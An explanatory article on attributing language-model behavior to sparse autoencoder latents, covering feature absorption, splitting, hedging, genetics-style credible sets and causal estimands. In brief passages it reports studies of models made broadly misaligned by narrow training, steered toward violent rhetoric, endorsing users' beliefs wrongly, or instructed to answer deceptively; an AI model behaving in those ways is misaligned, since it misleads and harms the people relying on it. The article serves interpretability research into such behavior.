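# Attributing a model's behavior to one of many correlated sparse autoencoder latents

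## Sparse autoencoders and the problem of naming one latent

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites each internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how neural networks produce their outputs, search these lists for directions that match something recognizable, like a language or a spelling pattern. When they find one, they often attribute some of the model's behavior to it. For example, OpenAI announced in 2025 that it had found a "misaligned persona" in GPT-4o while studying emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer makes it behave badly more broadly.

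Claims like this name a single latent, but several correlated latents often fit the evidence nearly as well. A reader who sees only one name can't tell how much better it fits than the others.

### What a latent is

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for every token, called the activation and written h. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, h has 2,304 entries.

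In general, none of those entries stands for "this word starts with S". Two common hypotheses, set out in the Transformer Circuits Thread (Anthropic's interpretability journal), are that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space and that they use more of these directions than the space has dimensions. They can do so because a high-dimensional space has room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions. This crowding is called superposition, and *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) presents SAEs as a way to recover the separate directions from it.

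An SAE does this in two steps, which Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write in essentially this form:

z = σ(W_enc h + b)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line encodes h as z, a long vector of non-negative numbers, most of them zero. W_enc is a matrix with one row for each entry in the SAE's list. Multiplying it by h measures how far h points along each row, adding b shifts the results, and the function σ sets the negative ones (in some designs, everything below a threshold) to zero. The unit that produces one of the numbers in z is a latent, and z_j is the activation of latent j on that token. The literature also uses "activation" for h, which comes from the model rather than the SAE.

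The second line decodes. Column j of W_dec is a vector as long as h, the decoder direction d_j of latent j, and the reconstruction ĥ is a weighted sum of these directions:

ĥ = b_dec + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … + z_m d_m

A latent with zero activation adds nothing to the sum. The full list of m latents is the SAE's dictionary. The dictionary in the example below has about 16,000 latents for activations of 2,304 dimensions, and roughly 59 latents are active on an average token.

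Training adjusts both matrices to make the squared reconstruction error, ‖h − ĥ‖², small. This error alone can't determine which sum of directions is the right one, because with 16,000 directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions, infinitely many sums give the same h. Designers therefore also require sparsity, either by adding a penalty to the training loss that grows with the latents' activations or by keeping only the k largest activations and zeroing the rest. They assume that any one token involves only a few of the properties the model can represent, so a sum with few terms is more likely to match them. A sparse sum can still fail to do so. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, point out that an SAE of infinite width could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly with one latent active at a time and still offer no insight.

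A latent is a unit of the SAE. A feature is a property that the model itself represents, and a latent may track it well, partly or not at all. Much of the literature uses "feature" for both. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) keep the terms separate in *A is for Absorption*, and the case they study shows why the distinction is useful.

### From a behavior to a named latent

The behavior in their case is naming the first letter of a word, which Gemma-2-2B can usually do. Each prompt contains a few solved examples ("tartan has the first letter: T") and then a new word with the answer missing. Suppose a researcher wants to know which latent provides the model with the information that a word starts with S.

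In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) describe the usual method, in which researchers rank latents by how closely their activations correlate with the behavior and then intervene on the highest-ranked ones. Ranking methods vary. Karvonen and colleagues compare each latent's mean activation on positive examples (here, S-words) with its mean on negative ones. Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the first letter from h, and then looked for the latent whose encoder row was most closely aligned with the probe's direction. For most letters, one or two latents were much more closely aligned than the rest. Choosing the single latent that worked best as a classifier gave nearly identical results.

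For S, in a dictionary for the model's layer 3, the winner was latent 6510. As a detector of S-words it has an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines the share of a detector's hits that are correct with the share of true cases it catches; a perfect detector scores 1.)

Next the researcher reads the latent's top examples, the passages on which it is most active. Public sites such as Neuronpedia display these on a dashboard for each latent. Language models now do much of the reading. In the procedure Karvonen and colleagues adopt, one model writes a description of the latent from a range of activating examples, and a judge uses the description to predict which new passages will activate the latent. The accuracy of those predictions is the latent's interpretability score. If 6510's examples are nearly all words like "sand" and "summer", the obvious label is "starts with S".

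So far the evidence is only that the latent and the behavior are correlated. To show that the latent affects the output, the researcher intervenes, most simply by ablation. Chanin and colleagues insert the SAE into the running model and add back the reconstruction error, so that the insertion alone doesn't change the output. Their metric is the model's raw score (its logit) for the correct letter minus the average logit of the other 25. They then set one latent's activation to zero on the word in question, run the rest of the model, and record the change in the metric, which is the latent's ablation effect.

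The other standard intervention is steering, which adds a multiple of the latent's decoder direction to h. Chanin and colleagues also tried a similar intervention, in which they zeroed the latent for a word's true first letter and set the latent for another letter to its average value on words that begin with that other letter. With the best dictionaries, at layers 7 to 9, this shifted a good deal of the model's probability to the new letter on average, but the shift was complete for some words and absent for others.

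Researchers use the same method to study behaviors that matter more than spelling. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, studied a model that became broadly misaligned after OpenAI trained it to give inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers to the same prompts, ranked the latents by an estimate of how much each had pushed the model toward the misaligned answer, and kept the top 100. They then steered with each of these in turn and had GPT-5 grade what the model wrote. The top-ranked latent also had the strongest effect under steering, raising misalignment by 53%. They called it "provocative", a label that fits the aggressive, often violent rhetoric the model wrote under steering better than it fits the latent's top examples, which GPT-5 described as long-form political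 argument.

### What the single name leaves out

Latent 6510 does not activate on the word "short", although the model can spell it and the probe classifies it correctly. In this dictionary, a different latent, 1085, activates instead. When Chanin and colleagues ablated latents on that word, 1085 had an effect above 6, while every other latent's effect was well below 0.5. They call this feature absorption, meaning that a more specific latent has taken over the general one's direction. A researcher with a broad sample of S-words would therefore get a clean result for 6510, while one who tested "short" would get a clean result for 1085.

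In that case the winner was at least clear within each sample, but two latents can also be nearly tied. For example, two latents in a dictionary might both activate on S-words and agree on 194 out of 200 test words. The remaining six words then decide which latent ranks first, and a fresh draw of 200 might well reverse the order. If the researcher publishes only the winner's name, readers can't distinguish this near-tie from a win by a wide margin.

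Some latents do rank far above the rest. The "provocative" latent also came first in a second case study, on a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have. But even there, Dupre la Tour and Mossing found many other latents in their top 100 that could push a model toward or away from misalignment. The ranking rule also mattered, since fewer of the top 100 could steer the behavior when they ranked latents by the difference in activation between the misaligned model and an aligned one. In a sharper example from Guo and colleagues, ablating the first-ranked latent barely changed the probability that the model would answer "Turkish", but ablating the 23rd did change it.

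The latents that score highest on a task can vary widely from prompt to prompt. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, scored SAE latents in Gemma-2-2B on six tasks, took the top tenth for each prompt, and measured what share of these were also in the top tenth for at least half of the task's prompts. The share was 41% for two-digit addition and between 2% and 5% for logic and science questions. Not all of this variation is uncertainty, because different prompts contain different words and the model may use different features on them. But the latents that recur are not always the ones that determine the answer. On a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right one of two names, ablating the 256 latents that at least half the prompts shared left accuracy at 100%, while ablating each prompt's own top latents cut the log-probability of the right name by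 12 to 20 nats. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared latents encode the sentence template and that the latents that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

Attribution can also depend on how the input is worded. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) looked for the connections between model components that carry out a task, and found that different phrasings of one grammatical task could pick out sets of connections with almost no overlap. This result applies to latents only by analogy. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) addresses latents directly and reports that a latent that looks interpretable on its top examples may stop activating when someone rewords the text without changing its meaning.

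An SAE's latents also depend on the random numbers that training starts from, so a second run on the same data can produce different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of latents were common to different runs of a 131,000-latent dictionary for Llama 3 8B. Gerasimov and colleagues found more overlap among 96 dictionaries for the older and smaller GPT-2, each about an eighth the size of the Llama dictionary. There a latent had a close match in another run about 75% of the time. Many latents came back in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The latents that came back also contributed most to reconstructing activations and predicting text, which suggests that a latent with a large effect is more likely to recur. But a researcher with a single dictionary cannot check directly which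 group a latent belongs to.

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, a 2026 paper, describes four dictionaries trained on one model of neutrino data. In three of them, gradually changing a single latent steadily moved the model's estimate of its own error, as the researchers had predicted. In the fourth it did not, because two latents, 661 and 144, shared the role. The steady response returned when the researchers changed both together. They thought of this joint test only after the single-latent test had failed, so its result is weaker evidence than the predicted ones, but in that dictionary the behavior is still better attributed to the pair than to either latent alone.

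Researchers rarely report this kind of uncertainty in their findings. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) argues that a circuit, the set of components that carries out a task, is an estimate from a sample, but that researchers seldom give it an error bar or test its stability. The same is true of a latent that a researcher picks from a ranking.

### How geneticists report a similar doubt

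Geneticists face a similar problem. A study of many people's DNA may show that a stretch of a chromosome is associated with a trait, such as height. The stretch contains many variants, places where people's DNA differs, and parents tend to pass neighboring variants on together. Geneticists call the resulting correlation linkage disequilibrium. If one variant affects height, its neighbors will be associated with height almost as strongly. If two variants always occur together in the sample, their associations will be identical, and no analysis of that sample alone can separate them. Zou, Carbonetto and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mapping from summary data with the “Sum of Single Effects” model*, define fine-mapping as narrowing such a signal down to a small number of potential causal variants. Often the data can't narrow it further, so geneticists report the whole group as a credible set,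 with a stated probability that it contains a variant with a real effect.

It is unclear whether interpretability researchers can report the top latent and its close alternatives together, with a probability attached. Another option is perhaps to test a group of correlated latents as one unit, as statisticians do with knockoffs.

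## How several latents come to share one feature

Credible sets and knockoffs both suit variables that are hard to tell apart because they are correlated, such as neighboring genetic variants. Latents that share a feature only sometimes fit this description, because an SAE can spread one feature over several latents in different ways, some of which leave the latents almost uncorrelated.

A latent fires on a token when its activation there is above zero. If latent A fires on a share p_A of tokens, latent B on a share p_B, and both together on a share p_AB, the correlation between their firing is

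r = (p_AB − p_A p_B) / √(p_A (1 − p_A) p_B (1 − p_B))

The numerator is the rate at which the two latents fire together minus the rate expected by chance, p_A p_B. Most latents fire rarely, so p_A p_B is tiny, and two latents that never fire together have a correlation only slightly below zero, about the same as two unrelated latents.

### Splitting

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues first described feature splitting in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) recounts one of their examples, a latent for base64, which is a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger dictionary, three latents replaced it, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks. No latent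 for punctuation in general remains, although the general category may be what affects the model's behavior.

Splitting a feature across several latents can reduce reconstruction error without reducing sparsity. Suppose the model's directions for commas and periods are similar but not identical. A single latent has to use one compromise direction for both, which leaves some reconstruction error. Two latents can each have the right direction, and only one has to fire on a given token because no token is both a comma and a period. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *C²R* that the usual sparsity rules apply to one token at a time, so nothing in training rewards using the same latent for a feature on every token.

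Chanin and colleagues found a clear case of splitting in a dictionary for layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B, where latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and latent 7657 on tokens that start with an uppercase "L". They test for splitting by training a probe on the single best latent, then on the best two, and so on, and they count a split whenever one more latent raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. The second latent raised the score by about 0.08 for the letter L, while no added latent raised it by even 0.01 for N.

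No token starts with both an uppercase and a lowercase L, so these two latents should never fire together. If each fired on 1% of tokens, their correlation would be −0.01.

Two latents can also be near-duplicates, with almost the same direction and firing on almost the same tokens. Whether training discourages this depends on the sparsity rule. If training penalizes the sum of the activations, splitting an activation of 1 into 0.6 on one latent and 0.4 on its duplicate leaves the penalty unchanged, since the sum is still 1. If training keeps only the k largest activations, the duplicate takes a place that another latent could have used, so it should survive only where the small difference between the two directions improves the reconstruction enough. Two latents that each fire on 1% of tokens and share 90% of their firings have a correlation of 0.90. Near-duplicates are the case in this section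 most like a pair of neighboring variants.

It is less clear whether a split is a mistake. The model may have one punctuation feature that the larger dictionary broke up, or it may have separate features for commas and periods that the smaller dictionary merged. We can't tell which from the dictionaries alone. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* shows that some latents in a larger dictionary contain information that the smaller one lacked, while others re-express information it already had. If a behavior depends on punctuation in general, attributing it to the comma latent alone is incomplete.

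### Absorption

Absorption arises when one feature occurs only alongside a more general one. For instance, every "short" token starts with S, but most tokens that start with S are not "short". Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption here makes an SAE sparser without worsening its reconstruction.

Let f₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and f₂ the direction for "is the word short". Both have length one, and they are perpendicular. The model's activation h is f₁ on most S-words and f₁ + f₂ on "short". The SAE has a latent for each feature, and the weights of both latents depend on a number δ between 0 and 1:

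- encoder rows: e₁ = f₁ − δf₂ and e₂ = f₂
- decoder directions: d₁ = f₁ and d₂ = f₂ + δf₁

Each latent matches its feature exactly when δ = 0, and absorption is complete when δ = 1.

On an ordinary S-word, h = f₁. The general latent's activation is z₁ = e₁ · f₁ = 1 and the specific latent's is z₂ = 0, so the reconstruction is f₁, which is correct.

On "short", h = f₁ + f₂. Now z₁ = 1 − δ, because the −δf₂ in the encoder row subtracts δ, and z₂ = 1. The reconstruction is

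(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

which is also correct. Whatever the general latent loses, the specific latent's direction supplies.

Only the sparsity penalty depends on δ. The activations sum to 1 on an ordinary S-word and to 2 − δ on "short". If a share p₁₀ of tokens are ordinary S-words and a share p₁₁ are "short", the average penalty from the two latents is

p₁₀ + p₁₁(2 − δ)

This falls steadily as δ rises, from 0.055 without absorption to 0.050 with full absorption when p₁₀ = 4.5% and p₁₁ = 0.5%.

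The conclusion also holds for the many SAEs that keep every decoder direction at length one. Since d₂ gets longer as δ rises, rescaling it to length one means z₂ has to grow to √(1 + δ²). The activations on "short" then sum to (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which still falls from 2 to about 1.41 as δ goes from 0 to 1.

The proof compares only dictionaries of this particular form, so it doesn't show that training arrives at δ = 1. To test whether it does, Chanin and colleagues trained a four-latent SAE on 100 million artificial activations made by adding up known features. When the features appeared independently, each latent matched one of them. When one feature could appear only alongside another, the general latent stopped firing wherever the specific feature was present, and the specific latent's decoder direction became a mixture of the two, as in the proof. They also found absorption in an SAE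 that limits the number of active latents and has no penalty on their sum. Using one latent where two would otherwise fire lets another latent fire, which improves reconstruction.

Absorption was often partial. In one variation, the general feature's strength varied between inputs. When both features were present at strength 1, the general latent fired alongside the specific one, but only at 0.22. When the general feature's strength fell to 0.75, only the specific latent fired. In another variation, the specific feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time. The general latent then fired at 0.67 when both features were present and at 1.00 when only the general feature was present.

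### Absorption in the first-letter task

A real example comes from layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, where latent 6510 fires on most words that start with S, but latent 1085 fires in its place on "short". The decoder direction of 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S-probe's direction, about a fifth of the figure for 6510. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) But 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of the S direction to the model's activation as 6510 does on other words.

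Latent 1085 presumably also represents the meaning of "short", so its large ablation effect could have come from something other than spelling. Chanin and colleagues tested this by removing the probe's direction from 1085 and repeating the ablation. The effect disappeared, so the small S component must have produced it.

They then measured how common such cases are, across all 26 letters and the dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents that Google DeepMind had released for this model. For each letter, they identified the main latent, or several if the letter had split, and collected up to 200 test words that the probe classified correctly while every main latent was inactive. A word counted as a case of absorption if one latent's ablation effect exceeded every other's by at least 1.0 and that latent's cosine similarity with the probe was above 0.025. The absorption rate is the number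 of such cases (scaled up where they had sampled) divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly.

Every dictionary they tested showed some absorption, including those they trained for two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in larger and sparser dictionaries. The measured rate is probably too low, because the rule leaves out words where the main latent fires weakly or several latents absorb the feature together. The rule also works only up to layer 17. After that, the model has copied the spelling information to the end of the prompt, so ablating a latent at the word has little effect.

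### The correlation that absorption leaves

Absorption removes much of the correlation that latents would otherwise inherit from features that occur together. Because it starts from such features, it is commonly assumed to produce highly correlated latents.

Take the shares from the proof. Without absorption, the general latent fires on 5% of tokens and the specific one on 0.5%, always together with the general one. Their correlation is 0.31, which is moderate at best. With full absorption, the general latent fires on 4.5% of tokens and the absorbing latent on another 0.5%, never together:

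r = (0 − 0.045 × 0.005) / √(0.045 × 0.955 × 0.005 × 0.995) ≈ −0.015

Both latents carry the same feature, but their correlation is practically zero. In a sample of 10,000 tokens, two unrelated latents would often show a correlation that far from zero by chance. With partial absorption, the correlation falls in between, at about 0.15 when δ = 0.5.

The figure also depends heavily on which tokens the researcher includes. Attribution studies rarely use a random sample of text. They use prompts that bring out the behavior, often with a matched set that does not. The same two latents look very different in such samples:

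| Sample | General latent fires on | Absorbing latent fires on | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens (5% are S-words) | 4.5% | 0.5% | −0.015 |
| Half S-words, half other words | 45% | 5% | −0.21 |
| S-words only | 90% | 10% | −1 |

In the last row, each latent is active exactly where the other is inactive, so their correlation is −1. A rule that keeps only groups with a high absolute correlation, like the purity threshold geneticists apply to credible sets, would reject this pair in the first sample and accept it in the third. A researcher should therefore compute the correlation on the data used for the attribution and report its sign.

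The same arithmetic applies when a feature splits into latents that fire on different inputs. In a sample of only L-words, the uppercase and lowercase latents would also have a correlation close to −1.

### Hedging and mixing

Splitting and absorption tend to get worse as a dictionary grows. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that smaller dictionaries have a different problem, which they call hedging. If a dictionary has too few latents to give every feature one, a latent can reduce the reconstruction error by mixing in part of a correlated feature that has no latent.

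Their simplest example has one latent and two features. On 20% of inputs f₁ is present alone, and on 5% it is present together with f₂. If the latent points exactly along f₁, the reconstruction misses all of f₂ on that 5%. Tilting the latent a little toward f₂ recovers some of it but adds a small error on the 20%. For an SAE that encodes and decodes with the same direction, the expected squared error is lowest when the latent contains about 0.24 parts of f₂ to one part of f₁. This tilt reduces the error from 0.050 to 0.038. In the SAE they trained, the ratio of f₂ to f₁ was about a quarter.

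A stronger sparsity penalty didn't keep f₂ out of the latent, because the latent fires on the same inputs whether or not it contains some of f₂. When f₂ was less likely to appear with f₁ than without it, the latent picked up a negative amount of f₂ instead, and a stronger penalty didn't help there either. It did help when the two features were positively correlated but each could appear alone.

To look for hedging in Gemma-2-2B, researchers added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continued training. If the old latents had contained parts of features that now had their own latents, their decoder directions should shift along those of the new latents. They did, and by more than along random directions. The effect was strongest in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer and fell sharply with size, but it was still above zero at 65,536, the largest size tested.

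Even a dictionary with enough latents can mix features if too few latents are allowed to fire at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) showed this with a toy model of five features. Each feature was present 40% of the time, so an average input contained two. Feature 0 was positively correlated with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. An SAE with five latents that fired two of them on average recovered all five features. They then lowered the average to 1.8 and started training from the correct solution, so that any change had to come from the training objective. The latents for features 1 to 4 each gained a positive component of feature 0, but no component of each other's features. When feature 0 was negatively correlated with the others, the components of feature 0 were negative.

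In a larger version with 50 features, the correct average number of active latents was 11. When the limit was an average of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when too few latents may fire, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the expected error, so training moves away from it. Raising the limit later did not fully correct the learned dictionary.

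The correct number of latents firing per token is hard to know for a real model. Experiments on Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B suggest that it is about 200, whereas many public dictionaries have fewer than 100. The dictionary that contains latents 6510 and 1085 has 59. It differs in size and layer from the dictionaries in those experiments, but some mixing of features seems likely.

Hedging and mixing therefore spread small positive or negative amounts of a feature across latents that mainly represent something else. How strongly these latents correlate depends mostly on how often their main features occur together. In the toy model, five latents carry some of feature 0, but four of them mainly represent features that are uncorrelated with one another. A researcher who steers with one of those four also changes feature 0, but would see no strong correlation among the four to suggest this.

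### Finding the latents that share a feature

No single measure detects all of these cases. The table compares four measures, and the SAEBench column refers to the absorption score that Karvonen and colleagues developed from the first-letter experiment.

| How the feature is shared | Activation correlation | Decoder cosine similarity | Tokens on which both fire | SAEBench absorption score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
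| Near-duplicates | High | High | Far more than chance | Counts a duplicate as absorbing |
| Split over different inputs | Near zero | Often high | None | Groups them as main latents |
| Full absorption | Near zero | Can be low | None | Detects it |
| Partial absorption | Low to moderate | Can be low | More than chance | Detects it |
| Hedging and mixing | Depends on the main features | Usually low | Depends on the main features | Can't tell it from absorption |

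Credible sets and knockoffs depend most directly on activation correlation. On ordinary text, this measure finds near-duplicate latents but misses any pair that shares a feature while firing on different tokens. A high correlation also doesn't prove that two latents share a feature, since latents for two separate features that often occur together would be highly correlated too.

**Decoder cosine similarity** doesn't depend on the sample, and it can link latents that never fire together. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* uses it to match latents between dictionaries of different sizes. According to Jin and colleagues, split latents keep a high similarity with the latent they came from. In the proof above, the similarity is also high (0.71) after full absorption.

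Real absorption can be much harder to see this way. Latent 6510 has a similarity of about 0.6 with the probe, and latent 1085 has a similarity of 0.12. If the two latents share only the S direction, their similarity to each other is about 0.6 × 0.12, or 0.07. Among 16,000 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, a few would come that close to 6510 by chance, so a search for its nearest neighbors would probably not find 1085.

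Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the average absolute similarity over all pairs of latents to judge whether a whole dictionary mixes features. In their toy models, this average is lowest near the correct number of active latents. On Gemma-2-2B the minimum was broad, and they recommend the measure mainly for ruling out numbers of active latents that are clearly wrong. The measure doesn't identify which latents mix features.

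Counting the tokens on which both latents fire is useful when the sample is large. For the pair that fires on 4.5% and 0.5% of tokens, about two joint firings would be expected by chance in 10,000 tokens, so finding none is weak evidence. In a million tokens, 225 would be expected, and finding none shows that the latents exclude each other. Many unrelated latents also exclude each other, such as one for French prose and one for Python code. An unexpected zero is therefore more informative when the decoder directions are also similar, though checking for both could still miss latents 6510 and 1085.

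**The SAEBench score** comes closest to measuring the sharing itself, because it starts from the feature. For each word that a probe classifies correctly, it adds up how much of the probe's direction the main latents contribute and how much the other active latents contribute. If the main latents account for less than the full amount in the model's activation, the word's score is

absorbing contribution / (absorbing contribution + main contribution)

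For example, if the main latents supply 0.2 of the direction and other latents supply 0.8, the score is 0.8. The score covers partial absorption and absorption by several latents at once, and it works at every layer because it involves no ablation.

However, Karvonen and colleagues report very permissive settings. The minimum contribution is zero and the number of latents that can count is effectively unlimited, so every active latent outside the main group with a positive contribution counts as absorbing. A small component from hedging or mixing therefore raises the score just as real absorption does. A near-duplicate also raises it, because it adds too little to the F1 score to join the main group. Latents with a negative component of the feature don't count.

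The score also needs a labeled concept. First letters can be labeled automatically, but for a concept like misaligned advice, someone has to decide which answers count, and any error in the probe carries over to the group. A reasonable probe, where one exists, is still probably the best place to start. A researcher can list the latents that supply the probe's direction on each positive example, then use correlation and joint firing to work out how they share that direction.

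### Training methods that reduce the problem

Better training might make such groups rarer. The C²R method of Jin and colleagues adds a penalty that considers a whole batch of tokens at once. For each latent i, it finds the latent j with the most similar decoder direction and adds

ρ² (‖Z_i‖ + ‖Z_j‖)

where ρ is their cosine similarity (or zero if that is negative) and ‖Z_i‖ is the square root of the sum of latent i's squared activations over the batch.

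A small example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose a batch has 100 S-words, 10 of which are "short". Without absorption, the general latent fires at 1 on all 100 words and the specific latent at 1 on 10. With full absorption and unit-length decoder directions, the general latent fires at 1 on 90 words and the specific latent at 1.41 on 10. The ordinary penalty, the sum of all activations, drops from 110 to about 104, so it favors absorption. The sum of the two norms rises from 13.2 to 14.0, so C²R penalizes absorption. The factor ρ² adds to this penalty, because it is zero when the two directions are perpendicular.

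This reversal is not guaranteed. Jin and colleagues derive a condition for it, which held for 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs they checked.

The experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of 65,536 latents and five training runs per method. Batch TopK, the baseline, keeps the largest latent activations across a batch. OrtSAE also penalizes similar decoder directions. A Matryoshka SAE trains smaller subsets of its latents to reconstruct the model's activation on their own, which pushes general features into the smallest subset. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

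| Method | Absorption | Latents per letter |
|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 1.096 ± 0.072 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 1.058 ± 0.022 |
| C²R | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 1.038 ± 0.024 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 1.067 ± 0.036 |

C²R removed about two-thirds of the baseline's absorption without worsening reconstruction. Its advantage over OrtSAE is within the margin of error. Some of the remaining absorption may be like that of latent 1085, where the decoder directions differ so much that ρ² reduces the penalty to almost zero. On Llama 3 8B, absorption fell from 0.147 to 0.041.

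The evidence on splitting is much weaker, although Jin and colleagues present C²R as a remedy for both. The intervals for C²R and the baseline overlap, and there was little splitting to remove, since even the baseline needed fewer than three extra latents for the whole alphabet. On Qwen3-8B, all four methods gave the same count. This count also ignores near-duplicates. The drop in average similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbor, from 0.33 to 0.10, is better evidence. It suggests that C²R leaves fewer latents with almost the same direction.

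Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption in the table, but their reconstruction was somewhat worse. Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption grew with dictionary size in every design they tested, but only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. However, *Feature Hedging* shows that these SAEs hedge more, because their smallest subset of latents is in effect a very narrow dictionary. Adjusting the weight of each subset in training improves the balance between absorption and hedging but eliminates neither.

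*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) changes the training text instead, replacing random tokens with a fixed mask. This breaks up the co-occurrence patterns that lead to absorption, and the paper reports less absorption on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B.

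## Deciding what the attribution claims

Whether a researcher can tell two latents apart also depends on what the attribution claims. Calling latent 6510 responsible for the model's first-letter answers could mean that its activation correlates with the behavior, that it carries information about the behavior that the other latents lack, or that changing it changes the output.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should name an estimand, the exact quantity an attribution is meant to measure. In their running example, if a classifier can predict from one layer's activations whether the model will refuse a request, then refusal is decodable from that layer, but the layer may not compute it. If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, then intervening there affects refusal under the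 tested conditions, but this doesn't establish that the layer is the refusal mechanism.

### Three estimands

Let z_j be the activation of latent j, z_−j the activations of the other latents on the researcher's list, and Y a number that measures the behavior, such as the log-probability of the correct answer.

The weakest claim is association, which researchers usually measure as a correlation:

corr(z_j, Y) ≠ 0

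Conditional dependence means that z_j still helps to predict Y when the other latents are known:

P(Y | z_j, z_−j) ≠ P(Y | z_−j)

Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, call a variable null when these two distributions are equal.

The third claim is about an intervention. Let H be the model's activations, F(H) the output that the rest of the model computes from them, and Δ(H) the edit that the researcher makes. The claim is that the edit changes the output on average:

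E[F(H + Δ(H)) − F(H)] ≠ 0

A toy model shows how far these can come apart. A researcher records four latents at the last token of each prompt. Latent A has activation 1 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest, and latent B fires on exactly the same prompts as A. Latent C also fires on half the prompts, independently of A. Latent D has activation 1 on every prompt. The output is

Y = 2A + D + W

where W is 1 if an earlier word has some property and 0 if not. The model reads W directly from the earlier word, and C happens to fire exactly when W is 1.

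| Latent | Correlation with Y | Informative given the other three | Average change in Y when ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.89 | No | −1 |
| B | 0.89 | No | 0 |
| C | 0.45 | Yes | 0 |
| D | None | No | −1 |

A and B are identical in the data, so neither adds information once the other is known. No observational score can separate them, but ablation does. C passes the conditional test only because it is a proxy for an earlier word that isn't on the list. The output depends on D, but observation can't detect this because D never varies.

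Conditional dependence is also sensitive to small changes in the data. If B occasionally misfired, A would become informative given the rest, while B would remain null. Candès and colleagues give a similar case with three variables, each of which can be computed exactly from the other two. All three are null, even though together they determine the average outcome. Adding a little independent noise to one makes the other two relevant again. Association can also miss dependence that conditioning reveals. If Y is 1 when exactly one of two independent coin flips comes up heads, neither coin alone is correlated with Y.

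Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found this kind of disagreement in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and took a probe that reads truthfulness from its activations. They then ranked the latents twice, by how closely each decoder direction aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to each latent. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 latents. Ablating latents that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 to 27% of answers, depending on how many they ablated. Ablating the same number of latents that ranked high only for probe alignment flipped about 6%, and ablating random latents flipped 1%. When they ranked latents on half the data and ablated them on the other half, the gap was smaller, with 12.2% flipped for latents high on both lists and 8.5% for those high only for probe alignment.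 Alignment with a probe therefore seems to be weak evidence that a latent affects the output.

### Intervention attribution

Guo and colleagues analyze this disagreement mathematically. Their estimand is the intervention attribution,

α(Δ) = E[Δ(H)ᵀ∇F(H)]

The gradient ∇F(H) gives the rate at which the output changes as each entry of H changes. The predicted effect on one prompt is the sum of each rate times the edit to that entry, and α is the average of these predictions over prompts. Steering adds a fixed multiple of the decoder direction d_j at the last token, and ablation subtracts z_j d_j at every token after the first. If the gradient along d_j is 0.3 on a token where z_j is 2, ablating the latent there should change the output by about −0.6. One backward pass per prompt gives the gradients for all latents.

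Guo and colleagues prove that observational scores do not in general determine α. Their simplest case has two prompts, with activations x₁ and x₂. Choose a direction v perpendicular to x₁ − x₂, and define an alternative model whose output is

F_t(x) = F(x) + t vᵀ(x − x₁)

The added term is zero at x₁, and also at x₂ because v is perpendicular to x₂ − x₁. Both models therefore give the same outputs on both prompts, and any correlation, rank test or probe fitted to those outputs is also the same. But steering by εv changes the output by εt more in the alternative model than in the original. Since t can be any number, the observations are compatible with a steering effect of any size, positive or negative.

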